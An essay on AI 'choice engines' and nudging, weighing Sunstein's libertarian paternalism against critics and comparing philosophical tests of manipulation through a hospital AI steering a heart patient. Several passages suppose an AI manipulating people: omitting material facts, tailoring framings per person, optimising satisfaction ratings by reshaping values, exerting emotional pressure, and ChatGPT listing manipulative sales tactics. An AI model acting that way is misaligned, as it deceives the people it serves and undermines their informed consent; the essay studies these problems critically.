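Sunstein starts from the weaknesses of nudges that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to have less effect on people who struggle to control what they eat, and who need the help, than on people who don't struggle. Home energy reports save households money on average, but some people would pay not to receive them. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A label can improve average behaviour while making some people feel ashamed and without changing the behaviour of those with the worst habits. An AI that knew each person could send the energy report only to households that wanted it and would use it.

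Sunstein most wants to prevent internalities, which are costs that people impose on their future selves. One cause is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits and too little to later ones. Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, who found that car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs, discounted at 4 per cent a year, as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price.

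Suppose an efficient car costs $3,000 more than its rival and saves $800 a year in fuel for ten years. At a 4 per cent discount rate, those savings are worth about $6,500 on the day of purchase. Buyers like the ones in the study would value them at only $1,000 to $2,500, so they would turn the car down. The internality is the roughly $3,500 they would lose by doing so.

A choice engine would ask a car buyer how he drives and what he likes, work out the running costs, and rank a few models as Good, Better and Best. It might instead show a single car labelled "Best For You" and let him see the others if he asked. Sunstein also imagines stronger versions. An engine for pension plans might ask "are you sure?" and require several clicks before an employee could pick a plan with high fees, or it might forbid the plan, which would be coercion.

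Sunstein also lists three dangers. An engine that knew only a buyer's age and income might give advice as crude as any label. AI systems might share human biases or have new, unnamed ones. And the people who build an engine might put their own profit ahead of the buyer's interests. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, it supplied ten techniques, including showing luxury models first to make the target price seem modest. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026), in *Algorithmic Harm*, note that personalisation can help or harm consumers, and that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable. Sunstein would update consumer protection law to cover choice engines, and he suggests restricting hidden fees and options clearly worse than an available alternative.

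These dangers all come from engines that work badly or serve someone other than the user. Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, is more worried about engines that serve the user well. In *Brave New Nudge*, his reply to *Liberal AI*, he writes that the "greatest danger is that it works".

### The chooser's advantage

Mill defended free choice partly by arguing that people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders who interfere have to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or not fit the case. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument against central planning, that no planner could gather everything individuals know about their own time and place.

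A superhuman AI might overturn this advantage by knowing a patient's history, habits and likely future wishes better than she does. Sunstein would still leave the choice to her. His engine would use its knowledge to personalise its help while keeping every option open, and he believes it could improve people's lives without violating their autonomy or dignity.

This proposal is attractive, especially compared with how people choose now. A car buyer without a choice engine is more likely to be in a showroom with a salesman paid on commission than alone reflecting on his values. An engine that worked for the buyer could warn him about the salesman's tricks and add up ten years of fuel bills in a second, and he could still buy whatever he liked.

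Sunstein usually argues that even a very good AI should leave every option open because people care about different things. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), he writes that nudges often have significant advantages over coercion when choosers differ from one another, and that the welfare argument for coercion is stronger when all or most of them err. But a superhuman AI could tailor a prohibition to each person as easily as a recommendation, so the differences between people would no longer count against coercion. Nearly everyone would also err compared with the AI. If welfare were all that mattered, the case for letting people opt out would therefore weaken as the AI improved. This is why Sunstein needs his appeals to autonomy and dignity, which, like Feinberg's argument that a person's life is her own, do not depend on who knows best.

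McCord thinks that Sunstein uses only part of Mill's argument and part of Hayek's. Mill also valued choosing because people develop their judgment by exercising it, and they might lose that judgment if an engine did the choosing for them. On McCord's reading of Hayek, people produce much of what they know about their own lives by acting under uncertainty and living with the results, so nobody could have collected that knowledge beforehand. A patient may discover how much her unfinished book matters to her only while deciding whether to risk leaving it unfinished. Until then, the AI could at most predict a judgment she has not yet made.

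### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's main standard for choice architects is that a nudge should make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein uses invented characters to explain this standard in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (2017).

Steering works well for people who already know what they want. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicines, but he sometimes forgets. His doctor sends him text reminders, and he is glad to get them. Ted wishes he had never started smoking but has been unable to stop. He quits when the government makes tobacco companies put disturbing pictures on the packets. Luke and Ted both wanted the result before anyone nudged them, and they approve afterwards.

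Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent said they did. Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, objected that almost anyone could admit to some such issue. The question also began by telling respondents that many people believe they have one, which Sugden called a classic nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. One British betting firm let its 2.7 million online customers lock themselves out of their accounts for a while by pressing a button. About 3,000 did so each week, or one in 900. That could add up to nearly 6 per cent of customers over a year if nobody used the button twice, so the figure doesn't settle the dispute. But switching on a choice engine to control one's spending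 is better evidence of wanting the help than agreeing with a survey.

Sunstein's character Thomas is a harder case. He has a serious illness and cannot decide whether to have an operation. He will follow his doctor's advice for or against it if the doctor stresses what he could lose by doing otherwise, and either way he will think he made the right decision. Sunstein concedes that the standard doesn't determine which advice the doctor should give, and that somebody has to ask directly which outcome would be better for Thomas's welfare. He adds that the standard still excludes some nudges, such as an employer moving the salads to the front of the cafeteria when the staff dislike them.

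Sugden argues that Thomas's case shows that a judgment which depends on its context cannot determine what the context should be. Thomas's judgment might also change. Shortly before the operation, he might look at a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein can say which judgment counts only if they assume that Thomas has latent preferences, which are stable and which he would reveal if he were fully informed and made no psychological errors. Sugden thinks that psychology does not support this assumption. If he is right, there might be no fact about what Thomas really wants for an AI to discover, even if it knew everything about him.

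Sugden also noticed an ambiguity in Sunstein's position that matters more for AI than for cafeteria layouts. Sunstein first says that people's own judgments are the "lodestar", then that the lodestar is welfare, and that their judgments are a good but imperfect test of it. The second statement would let a better judge of welfare replace the chooser. Sugden suggests treating deference to the chooser as the rule and the chooser's reliability as the reason for it. That is sensible among humans, but the reason would no longer hold if an AI were a more reliable judge than the chooser.

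### Approval after the fact

Engineers could try to avoid these problems by asking people later whether they were glad of the engine's help. But if the help changed what people wanted, their gratitude may prove very little.

Suppose a hospital's AI nudges 100 patients like Thomas toward an operation, and 90 of them later say they are glad. If 90 in 100 similar patients would also have been glad after a nudge in the other direction, the approval rate doesn't show which nudge was better. Among patients like Luke, by contrast, perhaps 95 in 100 would be glad of the reminders, while only 10 in 100 would be glad to have gone without them. The gap between those two figures is evidence for the reminders, but a hospital couldn't measure it by surveying only the patients it had nudged.

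Even a large gap can mislead if the nudge, or the experience it led to, changed the person's values. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) discusses life-changing decisions that people might be happy with whichever way they chose. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that someone nudged into such an experience may call the nudge legitimate afterwards only because the experience changed what they value. He looks for another test in his own account of big decisions, which weighs and combines the values a person holds at different times of life. An AI using this account would need to know how much weight to give a future self who might never exist without the nudge.

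Sunstein considers it highly relevant whether people approve of the result, though he sees the danger that steering can produce the approval itself, as at the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. Relying on approval seems reasonable when people approve because of something they have learned. In Sunstein's example, Jonathan used to talk on his phone while driving, but he stopped after seeing some vivid warnings and now cannot imagine why anyone would do it. If the warnings taught him how dangerous it was, his approval rests on a fact he could have considered beforehand. If an AI had merely found the words that would make him dislike his old habit, his approval would be another effect of those words.

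A superhuman AI could make this problem much worse, because it might predict which nudges people would be happiest with later. If its developers rewarded it for high satisfaction ratings, training would favour whatever left people content, including changes to their standards. The ratings would keep going up, so they could not reveal the fault. What people said in advance, once they knew what the AI proposed to do, would be better evidence. Luke and Ted would both have agreed beforehand, while Thomas could only have said that he was undecided.

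### Bias or preference?

A man tells his choice engine about his commute, and it ranks a hybrid as the best car for him. He buys a sports car instead. His purchase would look the same whether he overlooked ten years of fuel bills or thought about them and decided that the sports car was worth it.

McCord points out that a choice engine measures people against an ideal version of themselves, who has enough information and no biases. The engine must decide what counts as a bias, he argues, so it sets the standard by which it judges people's choices. The user feels that she is getting closer to what she really wants, but the system has partly constructed those wants. McCord calls this constitutional drift. The first time she consults the engine, her preferences are her own. The next time, they already reflect its earlier advice. By the tenth time, her preferences match its recommendations, and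 every measure of her welfare indicates success.

Sunstein's own account of present bias gives McCord some support. *Brave New World?* considers a man called John who thinks of next year's John as a different person who deserves less of his concern. If John were right, ignoring next year's fuel bills would not be a mistake. Sunstein sets this possibility aside and assumes that a rational person adds up his well-being over his whole life. Most people would probably agree, but that assumption is a view about how to live, and an engine built on it would treat anyone who disagreed as biased. By Feinberg's distinction, John has made no mistake of fact, so the engine would be correcting his values.

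The philosopher Danny Scoccia argues that nudgers do not defer to people's own ends. In an example from Sunstein, Gretchen eats high-calorie lunches in her employer's cafeteria. She knows they are high in calories and enjoys them a lot, and Sunstein stipulates that she has no bias. Her employer rearranges the cafeteria to make salad and fruit more prominent, and she starts to eat those instead and enjoys them too. If the employer had deferred to Gretchen's ends, it would have had no reason to move her from one enjoyable lunch to another. It acted because it gives health more weight than she does. Public nudges tend to favour health and saving, and few encourage indulgence.

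A personalised engine could answer this objection better than a cafeteria can. Sunstein observes that people can also be too patient, and that someone who always waits may miss much of life. An engine that served its users' ends would tell some of them to save less, work less or order the cake. Outsiders could check whether it ever did. If it moved almost everyone toward longer lives and larger pensions, it would probably be following its designers' or regulators' idea of a good life.

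An AI can give consistent advice without following the user's preferences. Kops and Tsakas, in *Choice via AI*, model an AI that may misread a list of options before recommending one. They show that if its recommendations meet a simple consistency condition, some set of preferences will always explain them, but usually several sets will, and the user's own may not be among them. An engine that always recommended hybrids might be ranking cars by fuel economy, or it might have failed to recognise the sports cars as options. Verifying that the AI's preferences match the user's requires stronger conditions on how it reads the list.

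McCord goes too far, though, when he says the engine necessarily decides what counts as a bias. Luke told his doctor that he wanted to take his medicines, so the text messages serve a standard he set himself. The man with the sports car could tell his engine to ignore fuel costs. If he hasn't, the engine could show him the ten-year total and ask whether he has taken it into account. If he has taken it into account, the engine should treat his choice as a preference.

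More generally, an engine could treat a habit as a bias only if the user has called it one. Ted would get help with smoking because he asked for it, and Gretchen could keep her lunches. But people who don't recognise their own bias would get information and no steering. A hard paternalist would find this unacceptable, and so might Sunstein, because many of the people he wants to help have never noticed that they neglect the future.

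### Can anyone avoid steering?

Defenders of nudging can argue that some default has to exist, as Sunstein and Thaler pointed out early on. Sunstein believes that choice architecture and nudges are inevitable, so objecting to them in general is pointless. He even counts a sunny day or a full moon as part of choice architecture, though no human may be responsible for it.

The philosopher Philipp Koralus disputes this in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). He argues that changes in wording affect decisions less than popular books suggest, and that researchers have to work hard to find ones that make a significant difference. Experienced traders, for example, are less prone to overvalue things just because they own them. Koralus also cites an analysis that found no remaining evidence for nudging after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results.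 He concludes that for many choices, many equivalent wordings lead to roughly the same decisions, so framing effects are not inevitable in those cases.

Koralus also distinguishes what people design from what merely happens. Many old cities took shape gradually without a planner, and nobody designed an unexplored rainforest. A full moon may affect a couple's decision to marry, but its influence doesn't reflect anyone's view about whom they should marry. Sunstein doubts that the distinction between acts and omissions makes sense. Koralus answers that a liberal government needs it, because such a government must leave alone the many things it has no right to stop.

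Koralus accepts that some defaults have to exist, because people would be exhausted if they had to decide everything. So a hospital's reply form must have some layout, but that alone doesn't justify choosing the one that produces the fewest refusals.

His argument about equivalent wordings is less reassuring when the one choosing the words is a superhuman AI. The experiments he relies on measure average effects, and wordings with the same average effect can still work differently on different people. Imagine two descriptions of an operation, each of which leads 60 patients in 100 to accept it:

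| Patients in 100 | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | accept | accept |
| 30 | refuse | refuse |
| 10 | accept | refuse |
| 10 | refuse | accept |
| **Total accepting** | **60** | **60** |

A doctor who could not tell these patients apart could use either description without favouring the operation. An AI that could tell them apart might give each of the last 20 patients the description that would make them accept, raising the number who accept to 70, or the one that would make them refuse, lowering it to 50. It could steer up to 20 people this way, using two descriptions that would appear neutral in any ordinary experiment.

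Such an AI could still claim to be neutral if it chose its words without regard to how it expected each patient to respond. For example, the hospital might give every patient description A, or the AI might toss a coin to choose each patient's description. The AI could not claim that its words had no effect, because it would know in advance which patients they would sway. On average, 60 patients in 100 would still accept. Some would decide differently because of the wording, but nobody would have picked the wording to get that result. Outsiders could check the AI's neutrality by comparing what similar patients had been told.

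A libertarian paternalist might object that the AI shouldn't leave a patient to luck when it foresees that a coin toss will lead her to refuse an operation she would have wanted. One answer is that the AI could give her both descriptions, tell her that people in her position often respond to the wording, and ask her to think again. One description would still have to come first, but she would know that the order might be affecting her. What she wants might then become clear under the philosopher Christian Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, in which a person has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to deliberate. But someone like Thomas may not reach a stable answer even then. If he doesn't, the AI would have no preference of his to serve, and a coin toss would at least keep it from substituting its own.

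### Choosing not to choose

Many people would rather not make their own decisions, though the critics so far have assumed that they want to, or at least ought to. In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, Sunstein describes a taxi driver who asks a passenger which route she would like to take to the airport. She may hate the question, because finding the way is his job and he almost certainly has satellite navigation.

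In *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (2014), Sunstein says people may choose not to choose because they are busy, fear making a mistake, find the question painful, or don't want to feel responsible if things turn out badly. An institution that makes them choose anyway, because it thinks choosing is good for them, is being paternalistic. This is awkward for McCord. If a woman wants her choice engine to pick a car so that she can spend the weekend with her children, someone who insisted that she exercise her own judgment would be acting paternalistically. The point also applies to Koralus, who wants AI systems to ask questions that help people think instead of nudging them.

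Sunstein accepts that requiring a choice is sometimes right, particularly where people need to learn or develop preferences. In many other cases, he favours "simplified active choosing", in which the institution asks people whether they want to choose for themselves or rely on a default. A hospital's AI could ask a patient whether she wants to pick her surgeon or take the one with the best results. Sunstein admits that even this question will annoy some people, who would have preferred the default without being asked.

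An AI that decides for someone at her request is not a paternalist, because consent rules out paternalism. Sunstein calls a satellite navigation device paternalistic about means, because it is supposed to find a better route to the driver's destination than he would. Sugden replies that the word "paternalist" is no longer useful if it covers every expert whom people voluntarily consult, including car mechanics and gardeners. He seems to be right. If so, much of the good expected from choice engines would need no defence of paternalism, because people could ask for it.

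People can also ask an AI for more or less steering. A patient who asks an AI to find her the best surgeon has not asked it to decide whether she should have the operation. She could ask it to decide that too, as some patients ask their doctors, but the AI should then follow the aims she has described, and she should be able to take the decision back at any time before the operation.

An AI has less justification for choosing on someone's behalf if it is only guessing that they want to delegate. Sunstein imagines two choice engines: Keep It Simple, which offers a few options and a little information, and Tell Me Everything. He suggests that people might choose between them, or an AI might assign each person to the one it thinks they would choose if informed and unbiased. A patient assigned to Keep It Simple might never see the fact that would have made her want to know more. Asking her would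 take a few seconds. Her answer would also be better evidence than the AI's prediction, unless the AI had first persuaded her that she would be happier not choosing.

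## When does an AI's nudge become manipulation?

If an AI manipulates a patient into accepting an operation, or into leaving her decisions to it, her consent is worth little. Most medical ethicists agree on this but disagree about how to recognise manipulation. The question matters to soft paternalists because, if Grill is right, manipulation makes a choice less voluntary.

Manipulation lies somewhere between coercion and rational persuasion, but not all influence between the two is manipulation. Someone who dresses smartly for a job interview neither threatens the interviewer nor proves anything about what she is usually like, yet few people would call her a manipulator. If all such influence were manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, nobody could rightly influence anyone except by argument.

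Some influence is unavoidable, as with the layout of the hospital's form, but that doesn't excuse every use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

### Three ways to steer a patient

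Take the heart patient who knows the survival figure and is inclined to refuse the operation so she can finish her book. The hospital's AI thinks she should accept, and it could try to change her mind in several ways.

It could tell her a frightening story about a man with her condition who refused the same operation and died on his kitchen floor seven months later, while his daughter was phoning for an ambulance. The story is true, and deaths like his are common among patients who refuse.

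It could send her the reply form with "keep my appointment" already ticked, this time with a note that her cardiologists recommend this choice and that she is free to change it.

Or it could tell her only truths that favour the operation: her surgeon is experienced, the pain is usually easy to control, and most patients go home within a week. It would leave out that most are too tired to concentrate for three months, which she would want to know because she has a book to finish.

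### Does it bypass her reasoning?

A definition of manipulation that required influence to bypass reason completely would exclude almost all ordinary manipulation, though many people do think of manipulation as bypassing reason. A subliminal advertisement would clearly fit the definition if it could make people buy a drink without thinking about it. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure don't work like that, and neither does any of the AI's methods.

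The philosopher Joseph Raz described manipulation more broadly, as influence that "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This definition is too broad if it includes every non-rational influence. Showing people gruesome pictures of what can happen to those who text while driving doesn't seem manipulative, even if the pictures contain no new information. Nor does asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of his own behaviour, though this appeals partly to his feelings.

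A more promising idea is that manipulators damage a person's reasoning without bypassing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Massimo Renzo's version, in which a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons. As a result, that person either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

By this test, the selected truths are manipulative. The patient may reason well about what the AI has told her, but she can't weigh three months of exhaustion it never mentioned. The story is manipulative only if the AI uses her fear to keep her from weighing her other reasons. If she thinks about both the man on the kitchen floor and her book before she decides, the story has given her something to reason about.

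Renzo's test also depends on which reasons count. An AI might hold that survival matters more than any book, and conclude that frightening the patient helps her respond to her reasons. That would still be hard paternalism. The test avoids this only if the reasons that count are those that matter by her own aims, as with material facts.

### Can a nudged person reason well?

It is less clear whether the ticked box damages the patient's reasoning. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to psychological mechanisms that exist to respond to such reasons. He rejects the assumption, common among critics of nudging, that defaults work by exploiting irrational habits. The patient can infer from a ticked box that somebody who knows about hearts recommends the appointment, and that is a reason to keep it. If Levy is right, a hospital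 that refuses to nudge her may be withholding a good reason and so threatening her autonomy.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, sympathises with Levy but finds a gap in his argument. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy says the mechanism misfires in such cases. But he describes these mechanisms only as fast, effortless and mostly unconscious, and Parmer thinks we would need to know much more about how they work to tell a misfire from normal operation.

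Parmer's own account starts from rules of thumb, such as doing nothing if you don't know enough to make an informed decision, or taking the first option that is good enough. On this account, a nudge is a feature of the situation that makes it possible to use such a rule. A person is nudged when something triggers her disposition to use the rule, though she may still not act on it. The ticked box on the hospital's form only makes the do-nothing rule available. The trigger is the patient's own judgment that she doesn't know enough to decide.

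Parmer argues that using a rule of thumb isn't necessarily poor reasoning, even though it ignores most of the relevant considerations. Nobody has the time or memory to weigh everything, so a good rule must be one that people can use. Some simple rules are also surprisingly accurate. For example, giving every advantage and disadvantage equal weight and adding them up can predict an option's quality better than a standard statistical model, especially when the options have many features that tend to go together. Keeping a default is sensible when an expert chose it and the person deciding knows little.

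Good reasoning also has to be flexible. The patient might decide that her book matters more than the recommendation, and untick the box. Or she might suspect that the hospital ticked it to fill its operating theatres, in which case she should give the recommendation no weight. Parmer proposes three conditions for a responsible nudge. The rule it relies on must be a good one for the situation, the person's own view of her reasons must help trigger that rule, and she must be able to stop herself from following it if she sees a reason to do something else. A ballot paper that led people to vote for whoever was listed first would fail, even if the candidates listed first happened to be better, because most voters would deny that being listed first is a reason to choose someone.

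The hospital's form seems to meet these conditions, if patients can stop themselves. Parmer knew of no direct research on whether people's own reasons interrupt a nudge once it has started to work. If they don't, his defence is much weaker.

Even a nudge that meets all three conditions can be manipulative. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better ones, at much the same price, by the tills. Customers take the first snack that is good enough, which is often a reasonable way to shop, and they could look further if they wanted to. The grocer doesn't undermine their reasoning, but he has arranged the shop so that their reasonable habit earns him money and gets them a worse snack.

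A superhuman AI could do the same in conversation. If it knew which reason would be good enough for this patient to accept, it could mention that reason first and rely on her to stop looking. Anyone who examined only her reasoning might find nothing wrong with it.

### Faulty beliefs, attention and emotions

In a 1996 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher Robert Noggle instead defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if the person dwells too much on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational feelings.

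A frightening story can pass Noggle's test because the patient is in real danger if she refuses, so some fear is appropriate. The AI would be manipulating her if it told the story to make her more frightened than the danger warrants, or to keep her thinking about the kitchen floor when she needed to think about her next few months. The selected truths fail because the AI is trying to make her believe that recovery will hardly disturb her life. The default passes if the AI uses it only to tell her, correctly, what her cardiologists recommend.

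Philosophers disagree about how to judge whether a belief or emotion is faulty. Noggle used the influencer's own standard, so someone who spreads a panic he sincerely shares is not a manipulator. Others, including Hanna and Sunstein, prefer an objective standard. Noggle's standard is hard to apply to an AI, since people dispute whether an AI believes anything. Under an objective standard, the AI's beliefs don't matter, but somebody else has to decide how much fear is appropriate.

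Anne Barnhill added that the lapse must be of a kind that is typically against the person's interests, or probably against them in the present situation. This condition would greatly favor a paternalist, because an AI that tricked the patient into an operation that was good for her might not count as manipulating her.

Noggle's test also has trouble accounting for pressure. A teenager can nag his parents for a phone without giving them any false beliefs. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made it clear that she will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. They counted this as manipulation, somewhere between persuading him and forcing him. None of the hospital AI's three methods relies on this kind of pressure, but an AI companion that a patient had talked to every night for a year could exert a lot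 of it by saying how sad her refusal would make it.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, where a person is not consciously aware of how someone is influencing her and could not easily become aware of it. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators find and exploit weaknesses in people's decision-making. A nutrition label steers shoppers, but it is not manipulative because they can see it and understand why it is there.

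This definition fits framing effects and subliminal messages, but it fits nagging and guilt trips badly because their targets usually know what is going on. Advertisements can also manipulate people who know they are watching one.

The default passes this test because the form explains the tick. The selected truths fail because the patient can't see what is missing. The story is harder to judge. She can see that the AI is telling her a story that favours the operation, but not that it compared fifty stories and picked the one with the daughter because she has a daughter. If the AI told her this, its influence would no longer be hidden, though the story might still change her mind.

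Martins Fritzen (2023), in *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy*, builds on the same definition to argue that AI nudges are more likely than ordinary ones to wrong people. She thinks a nudge wrongs someone when it manipulates her, and more so when it also infantilises her by making her dependent on it. She argues that AI nudges are hidden because nobody can fully follow the calculation behind them, and because people are so used to their devices that they stop noticing the nudges.

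An AI can also tailor its nudges to each person and revise them every time that person responds to one. An AI that runs a pension scheme could treat John, who gambles, differently from Anna, who already saves too much. Martins Fritzen cites research by Kosinski and colleagues, who found that a computer needed only 10 of a person's Facebook likes to judge her personality better than her colleagues could, and 300 to do better than her spouse.

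Her most distinctive claim is that an AI nudge can be wrong even if it leads to something the person likes. For example, Maria buys a ticket to Paris, and targeted advertisements keep recommending the Louvre, so she goes and enjoys it. Without the advertisements, she might have gone to the postal museum instead, and either loved it or learned from her mistake. Like McCord, and like Klenk in *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), she fears that people whom an AI always guides well will stop relying on their own judgment.

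Martins Fritzen is right that a superhuman AI could find weaknesses that no cafeteria manager could exploit. But she uses the word "hidden" too broadly. Viewers can't trace the calculation behind a film recommendation, yet they know it is a recommendation and can ignore it. If an untraceable process were enough to make influence manipulative, a surgeon who trusted her instinct about a patient would be manipulating him too. The test should be whether the person being influenced can find out what the AI is trying to get them to do and what it is using to do it, even if they can't follow the calculation.

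*Online Manipulation* also ties manipulation to a loss of autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* disagrees, arguing that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so the claim that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs experimental evidence. Parmer's grocer partly supports this, since his customers still guide their own actions. A soft paternalist therefore can't assume that every manipulated choice is non-voluntary. But ignorance of a material fact is enough to make the patient's consent non-voluntary, as in the case of the selected truths.

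### Indifference to reasons

Klenk thinks manipulators need not hide anything. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), he defined manipulation as careless influence. He later dropped the word "careless" because it suggested laziness, and a manipulator may plan carefully. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he calls his account the indifference view, because the manipulator is indifferent to whether he reveals reasons to the other person and picks his methods for some other purpose. People who share fake news often do it to show which group they belong to. They may not be trying to make anyone believe a falsehood, but they aren't trying to show anyone the truth either.

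This account suits AI because one can often apply it by looking at how the AI was trained. Suppose a hospital's developers reward the AI whenever a patient accepts an operation. The AI will then mention the survival figure, and perhaps many other good reasons, only because they usually persuade patients to accept. One could test for this by checking whether the AI also mentions a true and important fact that makes patients less likely to accept. An AI would pass if it told the patient with the book to expect three months of exhaustion.

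By the indifference test, the story is manipulative if the AI told it because people like the patient tend to give in to stories, but not if the AI wanted her to understand what refusing can be like. The default passes if its purpose is to convey the cardiologists' advice. The selected truths almost certainly fail, because an AI that wanted to show her the reasons would not have left out the one that mattered most to her.

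An AI with good intentions can still be open to the charge of manipulation. Klenk warns in his later work that paternalistic persuasion can use manipulative means to reach good ends, such as healthier behaviour. An AI that cared about the patient's heart health could still be indifferent to whether she understood her situation.

### What she would endorse

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), Tarsney defines manipulation by its effect on behavior, regardless of the AI's purposes or how its influence works. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it "tends to move its addressee's behavior" in that choice further from what "she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions".

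In those conditions, she has been given all the relevant information available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet, and enough time to deliberate given the difficulty of the choice. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions from the information. He wants conditions that researchers could create, at least approximately, so that they can observe what people decide.

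The word "endorse" also matters, because the question is what the better-informed patient would think appropriate for the patient as she is now, rather than what she would do herself. A fully informed patient would not need a second opinion, but she might well advise her less informed self to get one.

In practice, the test compares accepting the operation with refusing it, which is what the patient would do if left alone. When the AI's words tend to make her accept, they are manipulative if, on informed reflection, she would consider accepting worse than refusing, but not if she would consider it better.

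Tarsney defines deception the same way, but for beliefs. Suppose a patient thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of a full recovery, and would settle on 85 per cent under semi-ideal conditions. An AI that raises her estimate to 84 per cent hasn't deceived her, but one that raises it to 99 per cent has, because she is then 14 points from the figure she would settle on instead of 5.

Tarsney doesn't use an objective standard, such as what is really good for people, because it would invite AI paternalism. An AI built to make people act for their own objective good might exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise, or conceal evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people kept believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Developers or regulators would have to make controversial judgments about which beliefs are rational and what is good to tell such benign paternalism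 from malign manipulation. In effect, they would be training AI systems to spread their own beliefs and values. Tarsney adds that paternalism is generally unnecessary where everyone agrees about what is good. He takes no position on paternalism among humans.

He also thinks AI should meet a stricter standard than people do. People put up with a lot of mild manipulation from one another, such as a car maker who boasts of a safety award and doesn't mention that a competitor won a better one. They can do so safely because they know roughly what to expect and nobody is much cleverer than everyone else. A superhuman AI would be much cleverer than people, and they wouldn't know what to expect from it.

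Limiting semi-ideal conditions to available information causes a problem when the AI knows more than humanity does. Suppose it has discovered, from patterns no doctor has noticed, that the operation would probably kill this patient. Under semi-ideal conditions, she would see only the public evidence and would endorse having the operation. A truthful warning would lead her away from that choice, so it seems to be manipulative under Tarsney's definition. The AI could make its evidence available by publishing it. But if nobody else could understand the evidence, it is unclear whether publishing it would change what she would endorse.

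### The verdicts compared

The table shows the result of applying each test to the AI's three methods, assuming that her fear in the first case fits the danger and that the AI picked the story because it expected the story to work on her.

| Test of manipulation | Frightening but accurate story | Helpful default | Selected truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses or subverts her reasoning | Only if fear drowns out her other reasons | No, if she can judge the advice and overrule it | Yes, because she can't weigh what she hasn't heard |
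| Aims at a faulty mental state | No, unless the AI aims at too much fear or attention | No | Yes, because it aims at a false picture of recovery |
| Is hidden from her | Partly, because she doesn't know why it picked this story | No, because the form explains the tick | Yes |
| Is indifferent to giving her reasons | Yes | No, if its purpose is to convey her doctors' advice | Yes |
| Leads away from what she would endorse, if that is the operation | No | No | No |
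| Leads away from what she would endorse, if that is refusing | Yes | Yes, if it tends to make her accept | Yes |

The tests in the top four rows concern how the AI influences the patient, while Tarsney's concerns only the outcome. They disagree most sharply about the selected truths. If the AI keeps an important fact from the patient, but she would have endorsed the operation after a month with all the facts, then it has manipulated her by the first four tests and not by Tarsney's. It may still have deceived her about her recovery, on Tarsney's definition of deception.

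Tarsney defends his focus on outcomes with the example of a trusted adviser. Someone with an extremely reliable adviser might act on its advice without deliberating, and one could say that the adviser had bypassed her reasoning. He thinks what matters is whether she would endorse her resulting beliefs and choices on informed reflection. This is persuasive when the person has knowingly decided to trust the AI, but less so when the AI covertly bypasses her judgment.

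The tests can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the AI tells 100 patients, plainly and calmly, that the operation carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a stroke. Ten panic and refuse, though they would all endorse the operation on reflection. If the warning moves no other patients toward the choice they would endorse, it tends to lead patients away from that choice. It is then manipulative by Tarsney's definition, even though it passes the process tests. An AI trying to avoid manipulation in Tarsney's sense would have a reason not to mention the risk.

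That is uncomfortably close to the concealed side effects he wanted to rule out. His definition excludes hard paternalism, because an AI may not talk the patient out of a refusal she would endorse with all the facts. But it allows a soft paternalist to trick her into the choice she would have made if informed. Soft paternalists should not want this permission, since they step in because a choice is uninformed and the trick leaves it that way.

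An outcome test also depends on a forecast of what people would endorse. Researchers could estimate this by giving a sample of people all the information and plenty of time, but Tarsney estimates this would take thousands of hours for a single AI model, and he would leave most of the checking to other AI systems. For an individual patient, the best forecast might come from the AI steering her. That AI could then approve its own methods by predicting that she would approve of them.

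But a hospital couldn't rely only on tests of whether the patient reasoned well, because the grocer would pass them. He fails Tarsney's test, since his customers would probably choose the better snacks if they knew about them. So it seems wise to require an AI to pass both kinds of test. The AI should influence the patient by showing her reasons, and it should not lead her away from what she would choose with all the facts.

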